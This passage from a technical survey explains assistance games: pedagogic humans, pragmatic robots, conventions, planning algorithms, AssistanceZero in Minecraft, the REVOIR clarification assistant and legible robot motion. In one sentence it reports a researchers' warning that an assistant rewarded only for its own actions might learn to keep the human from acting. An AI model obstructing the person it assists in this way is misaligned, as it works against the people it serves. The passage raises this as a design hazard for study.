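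In the optimal solution, the robot starts with meat, which both dishes need. A human who wants soup then adds tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting produces no food, and Malik and colleagues call it suboptimal for someone working alone. But because a human who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes, the robot infers from the wait that the human wants a sandwich.

Counting units helps explain why this works. Suppose there are two turns, as in Malik and colleagues' pilot study with 12 people, and the robot goes first in each. The pair can then prepare at most four units. Soup needs all four, so a human who wants soup has to prepare a unit on both turns. A sandwich needs only three, so a human who wants one can wait on the first turn and still finish it.

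Adding bread would also be progress towards a sandwich, but it is riskier. The counter would then hold one unit each of meat and bread, so the sandwich would need one more unit of bread and the soup would need two of tomatoes. The robot would have to guess which dish the human wants, and the wrong ingredient would spoil the meal. If the human adds tomatoes or waits instead, the robot can safely add bread, because the dish the human wants still needs some. The human's action therefore informs the robot and also keeps it from having to guess.

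In this version, the human can signal any goal and the pair still earns as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fisac call this zero-cost pedagogy. On the kitchen floor, by contrast, stepping left to signal coffee earned the pair 1 less than it could have earned if the robot had already known the goal.

Malik and colleagues compare the optimal pair with a *literal human*, who chooses actions as if working alone, and a literal robot that expects this. The literal human picks at random among the ingredients their dish calls for: meat or bread for a sandwich, and any of the three for soup. They therefore pick bread with probability 1/2 if they want a sandwich and 1/3 if they want soup. Seeing them pick bread raises the robot's belief in a sandwich only from 0.5 to 0.6, but that is enough for it to go ahead with a sandwich, so a human who wanted soup and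 started with bread doesn't get soup. In simulations with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the literal pair failed up to half the time, while the optimal pair always made the right dish.

### The pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium

To interpret a wait correctly, the robot needs a model of a human who anticipates the robot's reaction. That human needs a model of the robot, which contains a model of the human, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that both players are rational and coordinate perfectly before the game. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaces these assumptions with a cognitive model of how people teach. The teacher in that cognitive model tries to give the learner the right belief, but the human in the paper's game, as in any CIRL game, teaches only as far as it helps the task.

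Their solution centers on Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ), the total reward the pair can expect from state s if the robot's belief is b, the human wants θ, and the two take actions a^H and a^R now. In the kitchen floor example, Q* was the value of an action to someone walking alone. The new Q is for the whole team, so it also depends on what the robot believes and will do next. In each turn, the robot acts first, and the human sees its action before choosing.

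The human is *pedagogic*, which here means Boltzmann-rational with respect to this team value:

P(a^H | s, b, a^R, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ)).

The formula is the same as before, but Q now includes the help that follows an action. Waiting can therefore score well for a human who wants a sandwich.

The robot is *pragmatic*. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the pedagogic human's choice probabilities as the likelihood:

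b′(θ) ∝ P(a^H | s, b, a^R, θ) b(θ).

The robot then needs to choose its own actions. It doesn't know θ, so it picks the a^R that maximises the average of Q over the values of θ it considers possible and over the human's likely replies:

Σ b(θ) P(a^H | s, b, a^R, θ) Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ), summed over θ and a^H.

Finally, Q itself is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next turn:

Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ) = R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) + γ E[Q(s′, b′, a^H′, a^R′; θ)].

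Here s′ is the next state and b′ is the updated belief. The robot picks its next action a^R′ by the rule just given, and the human picks a^H′ by the Boltzmann rule.

The definitions are circular because Q depends on the updated belief, which depends on the human's choice probabilities, which depend on Q. An equilibrium is a set of values, choices and interpretations that are consistent with one another. Fisac and colleagues compute one by working backwards from the end of the task and looking for a consistent set at each turn.

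The two-turn cooking game makes the circle easier to follow. The robot has just prepared meat and considers both dishes equally likely. Ignore discounting and any mistakes in the second turn. The human's four options then have these values:

| Human's first move | Q if sandwich | Q if soup |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 1 | 0 |
| Meat | 0 | 0 |
| Bread | 1 if the robot takes it to mean sandwich, otherwise 0 | 1 if the robot takes it to mean soup, otherwise 0 |

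Suppose the robot takes bread to mean a sandwich, and let β be 5. A human who wants a sandwich then waits with probability 0.497 and adds bread with the same probability. A human who wants soup adds tomatoes with probability 0.98 and bread with probability 0.007. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a human who adds bread wants a sandwich is 0.497 / (0.497 + 0.007), or about 0.99. The robot's interpretation therefore leads the human to act in a way that makes it correct.

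There is also an equilibrium in which the robot takes bread to mean soup. The human who wants soup then splits their choices between tomatoes and bread, the human who wants a sandwich almost always waits, and bread indicates soup with probability 0.99. In both equilibria, tomatoes indicate soup and waiting indicates a sandwich, because each action is useless to someone who wants the other dish, but bread can indicate either. A human who doesn't know which equilibrium the robot is using can therefore still wait if they want a sandwich or add tomatoes if they want soup.

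### Results in ChefWorld

Fisac and colleagues tested their solution on ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Making soup means chopping and then puréeing the tomatoes, and slicing and then toasting the bread. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toast. Both the human and the robot can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. The pair earns a reward only for the dish the human wants.

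In the illustrated case, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. In the second turn, the human waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that a pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup and the pair completes the recipe. The literal robot assumes that the human acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. A human who wanted salad could then leave the spinach to the robot, so waiting is much weaker evidence against salad, and the robot never switches to soup.

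The human does the same thing with both robots, so all of the improvement comes from the robot's interpretation, whereas in the office-supplies game it all came from the human. A wait, like a step on the kitchen floor, has no fixed meaning, and here it means the opposite of what it meant in Malik and colleagues' game, where it ruled soup out.

Fisac and colleagues also solved games with four recipes, starting from a robot that considered all four equally likely. These are the probabilities of cooking the right one:

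| Human's rationality | Literal pair | Pragmatic-pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The literal pair fails 29% of the time even when the human never makes a mistake, because efficient actions don't always distinguish the recipes. A pragmatic-pedagogic pair does about as well with a much noisier human (β = 2.5).

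The pairs differ little at β = 1, and the reward scale explains much of this. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so a human with β = 1 is at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to choose a perfect action as a ruinous one, compared with up to 148 times at β = 5. At β = 1, the human spoils so many dishes by accident that they can't send clear signals, and the robot couldn't rescue many of the meals even if it understood them.

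Both players change from one column to the other, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the human's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation. Malik and colleagues, whose faster solver can handle larger games, later separated the two effects by pairing each kind of human with each kind of robot. The humans in all these comparisons are simulated, and in the pragmatic-pedagogic column the robot's model of the human is exactly right, including the value of β.

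### Which convention?

Bread in the cooking game could mean either dish. Fisac and colleagues give a purer example of this ambiguity, in which a human presses a red or a blue button and the robot then picks up a red or a blue object. Pressing red for the red object seems natural, but the opposite code is also an equilibrium and earns the same reward, much like the two codes on the kitchen floor.

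The theory doesn't explain how strangers would settle on a code. If the human and the robot each choose a code at random, their codes match half the time, so the robot picks up the right object half the time, which is no better than if it ignored the buttons.

In many tasks, an action that fits two goals can come to signal one of them because the other has a better signal. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) analyses a teacher and a learner who start from a table of which signals fit which goals, then repeatedly adjust to each other. Its smallest example has the same structure as the choice between bread and tomatoes, where bread fits both a sandwich and soup, and tomatoes fit only soup. The learner initially gives bread a 1/2 chance of meaning a sandwich. Because tomatoes signal soup more clearly, the teacher responds by using bread for soup only a third of the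 time, which raises the chance to 3/4. The next rounds raise it to 5/6 and then 7/8, and it approaches 1.

Yang and colleagues prove that, with equal numbers of signals and goals and no initial preference among them, this process leads to perfect communication exactly when there is only one way to give every goal its own compatible signal. Bread and tomatoes meet this condition, but the buttons don't, because there are two ways to pair them with the objects. Every entry in the buttons' starting table is the same, so the probabilities stay at 1/2 however long the process runs.

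Lazarski and Fisac's method also starts from a literal human, and they point out that this starting point determines which convention is selected. In their example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. An L needs one more on top and one at the side, and a squat shape needs two at the side. A literal human who wants the L has no preference about which block to place first. If the robot initially gives the squat shape a probability below 1/3, a literal robot completes the L whatever the human does, placing a block at the side if the human placed one on top, and on top if the human placed one at the side.

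A pedagogic human who wants the L starts with the top, because a block at the side is slightly more likely to suggest the squat shape. Once the robot expects this, a block at the side can only mean the squat shape, and the pair builds it even if the robot initially thought that shape very unlikely. The players can work out this convention without discussing it if they start from the same model of a literal human and reason in the same steps.

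The method also needs a different best action for every goal. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) objects that pragmatic-pedagogic methods choose the best action for each goal separately, so two goals may share an action. Lazarski and Fisac's algorithm checks for this and, if it finds a shared action, reports that the game is outside its scope. They leave for future work the games in which an action narrows down the goals without identifying one.

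People can find a convention of this kind on the spot. Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016), in *Instantaneous Conventions*, had 22 students play a computer game with three boxes, each hiding a banana or a scorpion. The sender could see inside and mark boxes with tokens. The receiver chose which boxes to open, using one axe per box, and both players wanted as many bananas as possible. When there were two bananas and two tokens, senders marked both bananas 98% of the time. When they had only one token, they marked the *scorpion* 91% of the time to signal that the receiver should open the other two boxes. If the receiver had only one axe, most senders went back to marking a banana.

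The players had a new random partner on every trial and could not talk. Marking the scorpion was still the most common choice on the first trial where it made sense, and most receivers understood it because the task made one interpretation more useful than the other. With a single token, marking a banana would have secured only one of the two bananas.

With the buttons, the task offers no such reason. Game theorists since Thomas Schelling have observed that people often solve these problems with a *focal point*, a solution that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they independently name the same number from 1 to 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. Matching the button's colour to the object's is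 also a focal point.

A focal point helps only if the same thing stands out to both players. Aharon and colleagues give each equilibrium a salience score, and the players need to rank the equilibria in the same way. They tested language models, most of them older open-weight ones, on coordination questions from earlier studies of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the instructions called for coordination, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, the models favoured options in the middle, while people used a wider range of cues. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans closed the gap. A robot may therefore need to learn what is salient to people, as Fisac and colleagues suggest, because its own default may not match theirs.

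Differences in effort can also break the tie. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) shows that independently trained agents can agree on a code if some messages take more effort than others and some goals are more common. Suppose the human wants the red object 80% of the time, and pressing the blue button takes 1 unit of effort while pressing the more distant red one takes 2. Using blue for red and red for blue takes 1.2 units on average, and matching the colours takes 1.8. A robot that minimises effort would therefore use the less intuitive code, and it and a human who goes by colour would misunderstand each other every time. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict in programs written by language models, which coordinated sometimes on the names of the options and sometimes on the structure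 of the game.

When several codes are equally good and partners have no way to agree on one, it can be best to use none of them. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two strangers who each pick one of ten unlabelled levers and earn 1 if they pick the same one. They can only guess, so they earn 0.1 on average. If one lever is worth 0.9 instead of 1, both should pick it, because it is the only lever they can both single out. Agents trained to play well with themselves always settle on one of the levers worth 1, and then fail when they meet an agent that settled on another. Hu and colleagues train agents with partners whose labels for equivalent options have been shuffled, and these agents learn to pick the 0.9 lever.

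A human or robot may also choose an action that isn't the best for the task because their partner can predict it without a prior agreement, as with the 0.9 lever. Unlike the step left on the kitchen floor, choosing that lever conveys no information about anyone's goal.

Hayler and colleagues tested language models on a game that combines both considerations. One player sees a cat or a dog and can either switch a light on or off for free, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the other player sees the animal too. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Players who have agreed on a code earn 10 by using the light. Strangers who choose codes at random and act on the signal earn 0 on average, so they should remove the wall and earn 5. Gemini 3 Pro used the light, with "on" meaning cat. GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog, and its written reasoning described this as the natural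 convention.

More capable models didn't reliably do better. Two small models paid for the wall nearly every time, while the recent GPT-5.6 Sol paid much less often than GPT-5.2. Giving both players a short text of coordination principles led the models to take the safe 5 consistently. The principles work like the advance agreement in the CIRL game but are much less demanding, since they don't have to mention cats, dogs or lights.

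A human and a robot who work together repeatedly can also learn a convention from experience. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (Mohan and Biro, 2026), pairs of people saw two coloured squares at a time and were rewarded for choosing the same one. Over hundreds of trials, some pairs developed an arbitrary ranking of seven colours and used it to decide every choice. When experienced players joined new partners, conventions formed faster, but the new pairs didn't reproduce the old rankings. A robot that has learned a convention with one user will probably need to learn another with the next.

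Learning can also fail if both sides adapt at once. If the human and the robot each switch codes after every mistake, they will keep misunderstanding each other indefinitely. *NestRL* (2026) argues more generally that a robot that treats the human's behaviour as fixed may cause it to change further, and that the two may not converge. The robot therefore has to consider how the human will respond to its adjustments.

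### Knowing what the robot believes

Even with a shared convention, the pedagogic human has to know what the robot currently believes, because the best signal depends on that belief. This is why the belief b appears in the human's choice rule. A human who wants soup has good reason to correct a robot that expects salad, but much less reason to signal if the robot is already making soup.

Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the human can't observe the robot's belief b. They assume that the human can calculate it or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and they treat errors in this estimate as part of the noise in the human's choices. The human could in principle calculate b, because both players know the prior and see every action. But the human would also have to know how the robot interprets each action and carry out the same Bayesian updates.

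Treating the errors as noise is reasonable if they are small and unsystematic, but it poorly describes someone who is confidently wrong about what the robot has understood. Suppose someone in ChefWorld wants salad and wrongly thinks the robot has already worked this out. They might leave the spinach to the robot and wait. A pragmatic robot that was still unsure would take the wait as evidence that they want soup.

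Misyak and colleagues tested how much shared knowledge matters. Both players could normally see shadows on the ground that showed how many boxes held bananas. On some trials a wall hid the shadows from the receiver, who then couldn't tell whether a single token marked a banana or the only scorpion. Senders marked the scorpion 91% of the time when the receiver could see the shadows. When the receiver couldn't, they marked the scorpion 48% of the time and a banana 50% of the time. Senders clearly considered what their partner knew, but without that shared knowledge they no longer agreed on a signal.

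Those senders could see the wall, but someone cooking with a robot can't see what the robot knows and has to infer it from the ingredient the robot picks up next.

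## Computing these policies, from small games to Minecraft

The human's choices and the robot's interpretation of them depend on each other, and a designer has to deal with this to compute the best policies in advance.

If the human followed a fixed policy, the robot would face a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden and the planner acts on its belief about that part. The planner could use the fixed policy to update its belief after each human action. In a CIRL game, the planner has to find the human's policy too, so the update rule is also unknown. Planning for several players who see different things is generally much harder than solving a POMDP. General methods take doubly exponential time, so even tiny problems can be impractical to solve.

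### A coordinator who cannot see the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this circularity with an idea from decentralised control. They introduce an imaginary coordinator who sees whatever both players can see, but not θ. In each turn, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a *decision rule*, which lists one action for every possible θ. In the cooking game, the robot might get "prepare meat" and the human "add tomatoes if you want soup, wait if you want a sandwich". The human then takes the action listed for their own goal. Because the coordinator wrote the rule, it knows what that action implies about θ.

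This leaves only one decision-maker, and the game becomes a POMDP. Each of its |S|·|Θ| hidden states pairs a world state with a value of θ. In most games with several players, the hidden state also has to include everything each player has privately observed so far, a record that keeps growing. Here the only private information is θ, which never changes, so the players can act optimally using only the current state and the robot's belief, plus θ for the human.

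The remaining difficulty is the number of actions. The coordinator chooses a decision rule and a robot action together, so it has |A^H|^|Θ| · |A^R| options. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, each player can prepare either ingredient or do nothing. A decision rule assigns one of these three actions to each recipe, so there are 3³ = 27 rules, or 81 options when combined with the robot's three actions. With six recipes, there are 2,187 options.

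The work grows even faster because the planner has to compare *conditional plans*, each consisting of an action now and a further plan for each action the human might take. With 81 options and three possible human actions, there are 81⁴ (about 43 million) two-turn plans before the planner discards the inferior ones.

### Computing the human's reply during planning

Most of those decision rules are poor, and Malik and colleagues found a way to skip them. The human knows θ, so if they also know what the robot will do after each of their actions, they can work out their own best action. The planner can compute the human's best action in the same way.

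Let σ be a plan for the robot alone, consisting of an action a^R and a further plan v(a^H) for each human action a^H. Working backwards from the end of the game, the planner already has α_v(s′; θ), the total reward that each further plan v earns from state s′ when the human wants θ. The value of σ is then

α_σ(s; θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max Σ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) α_v(a^H)(s′; θ),

where the maximum is over the human's actions and the sum is over the next states. A step of this kind, which values a decision by the value of what follows, is a Bellman update. The modification is the maximum, which puts the human's best reply inside the update.

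The circular dependence disappears because a plan specifies what the robot will do after each human action, whatever it believes at the time, so the planner can find the human's reply separately for each θ without knowing any beliefs. The planner uses the robot's belief about θ only at the end, to pick the plan with the highest average value over θ.

Suppose the cooking game has two turns, both dishes are equally likely, and the robot starts with meat. If the robot plans to add tomatoes next whatever the human does, a human who wants soup can get it but one who wants a sandwich can't, so the plan's average reward is 0.5. If the robot plans to add bread when the human waits and tomatoes when the human adds tomatoes, the human can get either dish, and the average is 1. The planner selects this second plan, so the human signals a sandwich by waiting and soup by adding tomatoes.

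Malik and colleagues prove that the result is optimal for the pair. The planner now chooses among |A^R| actions, or 3 instead of 81 in the game with three recipes. They timed both versions on games with two ingredients, using a computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
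| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

Extra ingredients are more of a problem than extra recipes. With three ingredients, the standard version had not finished after two hours, while the modified version took five seconds. Each new ingredient gives the robot another action and means every plan must account for another human action. The modified update removes neither.

The new update also works for people who make mistakes, whereas the 2016 reduction needed a perfectly rational human. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighted by how likely the human is to choose each one given its value. This covers Boltzmann-rational humans and any others whose choice probabilities depend only on those values.

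For larger games, Malik and colleagues put the update into approximate solvers, including one that samples possible futures instead of listing them all. They solved a cooking game with about 10¹⁰ states this way. This is still far from real-time planning on a robot. Lazarski and Fisac describe planning over beliefs as intractable while the robot is running, and their own one-round method covers only a special class of games.

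### How hard the problem is in the worst case

A better algorithm will not remove the difficulty altogether. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* that finding a nearly optimal pair of policies is hard even if the game lasts one round and the human's action only sends a signal.

Suppose a diner has ten buttons, a robot can cook any of a thousand dishes, and each dish would satisfy some of the diner's possible cravings. The pair needs a code that assigns a dish to each button. The best code uses the ten dishes that together satisfy the most cravings. Finding them is the maximum coverage problem, a classic hard problem in computer science. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage, about 63%, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. A long task also requires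 planning over beliefs.

The paper's main result is that two players can learn to reach this 63%. In each of T rounds, the human sees a new θ and acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward. The benchmark is the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds. The algorithms run in polynomial time and earn at least 1 − 1/e of the benchmark, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand on a codebook that lets the human announce changes of policy, the shortfall grows only as √T, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

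Like Malik and colleagues' update, the method relies on the human's best reply being easy to find once the assistant's policy is fixed, so it only has to search the assistant's policies. There are still too many to list, but approximation algorithms can exploit their diminishing returns. In the diner's case, another button adds less when the existing ones already cover most cravings. The human then follows a plan that rarely changes, and the assistant runs a separate learner for each human action so that it can readjust after a change.

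These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The assistant must observe the reward, which the robot in a CIRL game does not, the human must run the prescribed algorithm, and the sequence of preferences must be fixed in advance. If preferences can depend on the players' earlier actions, the shortfall can grow in proportion to T whatever algorithm they use. With three possible preferences and only two signals, an adversary can force an expected shortfall of at least T/6. The kitchen and cooking examples involve long interactions under a single preference, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave for future work.

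### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues gave up exact solutions to handle a far larger game. In their version of Minecraft, a block-building video game, a human and an assistant construct a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and only the human sees the blueprint. Each of the 1,100 cells holds one of ten block types, including air, and θ is the complete house. This gives more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier work had fewer than 20. The reward is +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

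One approach in Minecraft is to fix the human's policy first, using a model of how people build, and then look for the assistant's best response. This removes the circular dependence between the two policies, but the remaining POMDP is enormous. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed on it. The shared reward also depends on the human's actions, so the assistant could hardly detect the effect of its own. Its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost reward, so it learned to do almost no building.

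AssistanceZero treats predicting the goal and choosing an action as separate problems. The simulator knows the true house during training, so a neural network can learn to predict it from examples, much as an image classifier learns from labelled photographs. The network reads the history of the game and has four outputs:

- the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house;
- the probability of each action the human might take next;
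- a probability for each of the assistant's own actions;
- an estimate of the total future reward.

The last two outputs come from AlphaZero, an algorithm that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game, concentrating on the promising ones. The search requires the result of each move and the reward, but in an assistance game both depend on θ, which the assistant can't observe. AssistanceZero uses the first two outputs to estimate them. In each simulated turn, it tries an assistant action, samples a human action from its predictions, and averages the reward over the possible houses. It then updates its prediction of the house based on the sampled human action and continues the simulation. The search therefore accounts for what the assistant would learn by watching the human.

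Predicting each cell separately makes this manageable, because the network outputs 11,000 probabilities for the house instead of listing the possible houses. Since the reward is a sum over cells, those probabilities are enough to compute the expected reward of placing or breaking a block.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated human on houses that had not appeared in training.

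| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best PPO variant was rewarded only for the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by keeping the human from acting. AssistanceZero did just as well with its search switched off after training, so its advantage does not come from extra computation during play.

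The simulated human in this table imitates recorded players. For the later experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour, and the near-optimal ones common in the theory matched people poorly. Models trained to maximise reward predicted people's actions poorly and finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Pure imitation predicted actions best but built too slowly, finishing 17%. The model they chose, piKL, uses a tree search that stays close to the imitated behaviour. It finished 44% and predicted actions almost as well as pure imitation.

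Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with a network trained to imitate that expert. Such imitation is the usual first step in turning a language model into a chatbot. Participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5 on average, the imitator at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The study is small, but the comparison with the imitator is convincing because it agrees with simulations in which the imitator built about 3% of the house and AssistanceZero 26%.

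### What became of teaching

A human who teaches has to consider what the assistant believes, but the human policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition depends only on the state and θ. They cite the CIRL paper, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. That paper instead proves that some optimal pair of policies depends on the state and the robot's belief.

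In practice the human model is less restricted than the definition, because it has a memory and can react to what the assistant did earlier. But its search plans as if the assistant will do nothing. An action that is worse for the building can be worthwhile only because of the assistant's later help, so the search will never favour such an action, and any teaching has to come from the imitated behaviour.

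That behaviour comes from 18 recorded sessions with five people. In nine sessions the person built alone. In the other nine an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint, and the two could communicate only by watching each other build. People had a reason to teach in the assisted sessions, but they showed little sign of behaving very differently. A model trained only on the solo sessions predicted the assisted ones nearly as well as one trained on assisted sessions, with an average prediction error (cross-entropy) of 2.15 against 2.06. This measure covers every movement and block, so it could easily miss occasional teaching.

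AssistanceZero is therefore a best response to people who mostly just build. This makes it closer to Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model, which treats the user as part of the environment, than to the full CIRL game.

Laidlaw and colleagues say that the assistant shows "emergent behaviors like understanding pragmatic communication and learning from corrections". Learning from corrections is better supported. In their example, the assistant builds the walls too high, the human breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the others. Several participants were impressed by this. But removing a wrong block itself earns reward, so the human gives up no reward by doing it. A robot that assumed its partner was just building could also infer the same height, because houses have regular shapes.

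The same goes for another of the paper's examples, in which the human outlines the foundation and the assistant digs out the rest. The outline has to be dug anyway. People may dig it first to show the assistant what to dig, which would be teaching that takes no extra work, or because it is a natural place to start. The study did not compare AssistanceZero with an otherwise identical assistant that takes actions literally, so it can't show whether pragmatic interpretation contributed to the results.

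### Language-model assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues end by proposing to train chatbots as players in an assistance game. Messages would be the actions, θ would be a written description of what the user wants, and language models would simulate the user and judge the result. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation.

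In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) define such a game and build an assistant for it called REVOIR. They fix a model of the user, which again turns the game into a POMDP. The solvers described above can't handle goals and actions written in ordinary language, so REVOIR plans only one step ahead. A language model proposes a few interpretations of the request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its response. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of the exchange.

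A robot has less reason to ask about the goal first if the user can correct a mistake afterwards. On the kitchen floor, a robot that didn't know the goal earned 2 on average by guessing and 4 by choosing correctly. Suppose that any exchange of messages reduces the reward by 1 and that a wrong first attempt does no harm. With only one attempt, the robot should ask, since that earns 3. If the user can correct it, guessing earns 4 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 3.5, so the robot should act first. In tests on ambiguous questions with a small language model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer clarifications, counting both questions and corrections, when corrections were possible than when they weren't.

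On a benchmark of simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Letting a model reason for longer did not have this effect. GPT-5.4-mini asked very little on the ambiguous questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. All these tests used simulated users. A planner that looks one step ahead can also miss a question that is useful only in combination with a later one.

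Other systems differ mainly in where the list of possible goals comes from and whether the assistant learns when to ask. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a language model adds, removes and ranks candidate goals during the conversation, so nobody has to list them beforehand. *MindZero* (2026) covers helpers that watch without speaking. They have to generate hypotheses about the goal at every step, and they lose time if they commit to a wrong one or wait too long. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant to ask questions. The researchers remove some details from an image description and reward the assistant for recovering them from simulated users, some of whom run out of patience. The researchers then test the assistant with real people.

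REVOIR's simulated users answer questions and correct mistakes, but the model doesn't make them choose their wording based on what the assistant will infer from it. If REVOIR interprets a request pragmatically, this is because its language model has learned from human text what people usually mean. Similarly, any teaching in Minecraft had to come from the recorded players.

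## Robot actions that depart from the efficient choice

REVOIR gives up some reward to ask a question because the answer may improve what it does next. Robots that share a space with people can also give up some reward to convey or gather information through movement. A robot arm can take a longer path that shows a person where it is going, which helps the person make better decisions. A car can edge towards another lane to see how the driver there reacts, and use that reaction to make better decisions itself.

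### Legible motion

Suppose a person and a robot are clearing a table and two objects are left. The person wants to know early which one the robot is reaching for, so they can take the other. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish two properties of motion. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Reaching straight for an object is predictable, but if the two objects are close together, the straight paths to them look much the same at first, so the observer has to wait to tell which one the robot is reaching for.

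Here the person has to infer the robot's goal from its behaviour. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the person expects an efficient robot, and gives each path a probability proportional to exp(−C), where C is the path's cost, such as its length. This is the Boltzmann rule again, with cost as negative reward. Once the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, the person's probability for a goal G is approximately

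P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)),

where V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given point. The cost already spent, C(S→Q), is the same for every goal, so it cancels. What remains is how much closer the robot has come to each goal.

The legibility of a whole path ξ is the average probability of the true goal G* along the way, with more weight on the early part:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

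A simple weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the path's duration. A path would score 1 if the observer were certain of the goal from the start.

For example, two cups stand 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 9 cm to the left and the other 9 cm to the right. The robot's goal is the right-hand cup, but the observer initially considers both cups equally likely to be the goal. The straight path is 41 cm long. The robot could instead move 15 cm diagonally to a point directly in front of the right-hand cup, then 28 cm straight ahead. Each centimetre carries a penalty of 0.5, and the hand moves at a constant speed.

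| Path | Length | Probability of right-hand cup after 15 cm | Distance moved when it reaches 90% | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 41 cm | 0.75 | 23 cm | 0.72 |
| Bent | 43 cm | 0.93 | 13 cm | 0.83 |

At 10 cm per second, the bent path takes 0.2 seconds longer but reveals the goal one second earlier. Suppose the person waits until they are 90% sure of the goal and then needs 4 seconds to fetch what goes in the cup. The pair finishes after 6.3 seconds with the straight path and 5.3 seconds with the bent one. If fetching takes only 1 second, the person finishes before the robot on either path, and the bent path delays the pair by 0.2 seconds. As with human teaching, the inefficient action helps only if the other player has something to decide and the decision affects the result.

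Dragan and Srinivasa compute legible paths by starting with the predictable path and repeatedly adjusting it to raise its legibility score. The resulting paths swing away from the other object, and the swing has to be wider when the objects are closer together. This resembles the way an animator exaggerates a gesture, although nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate. If the goal is the middle of three objects, the straight path is already the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest a different object.

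### The limit on exaggeration

In Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), *Generating Legible Motion*, the optimisation sometimes never stops. With two goals and a cost based on squared speed, moving further from the wrong goal always raises the score, so the optimiser keeps widening the path without limit. This happens because the cost of the path so far cancels out of the formula, so a very long detour doesn't count against the true goal as long as it counts more heavily against the other one. A real observer would consider other explanations, such as a malfunction or a third goal.

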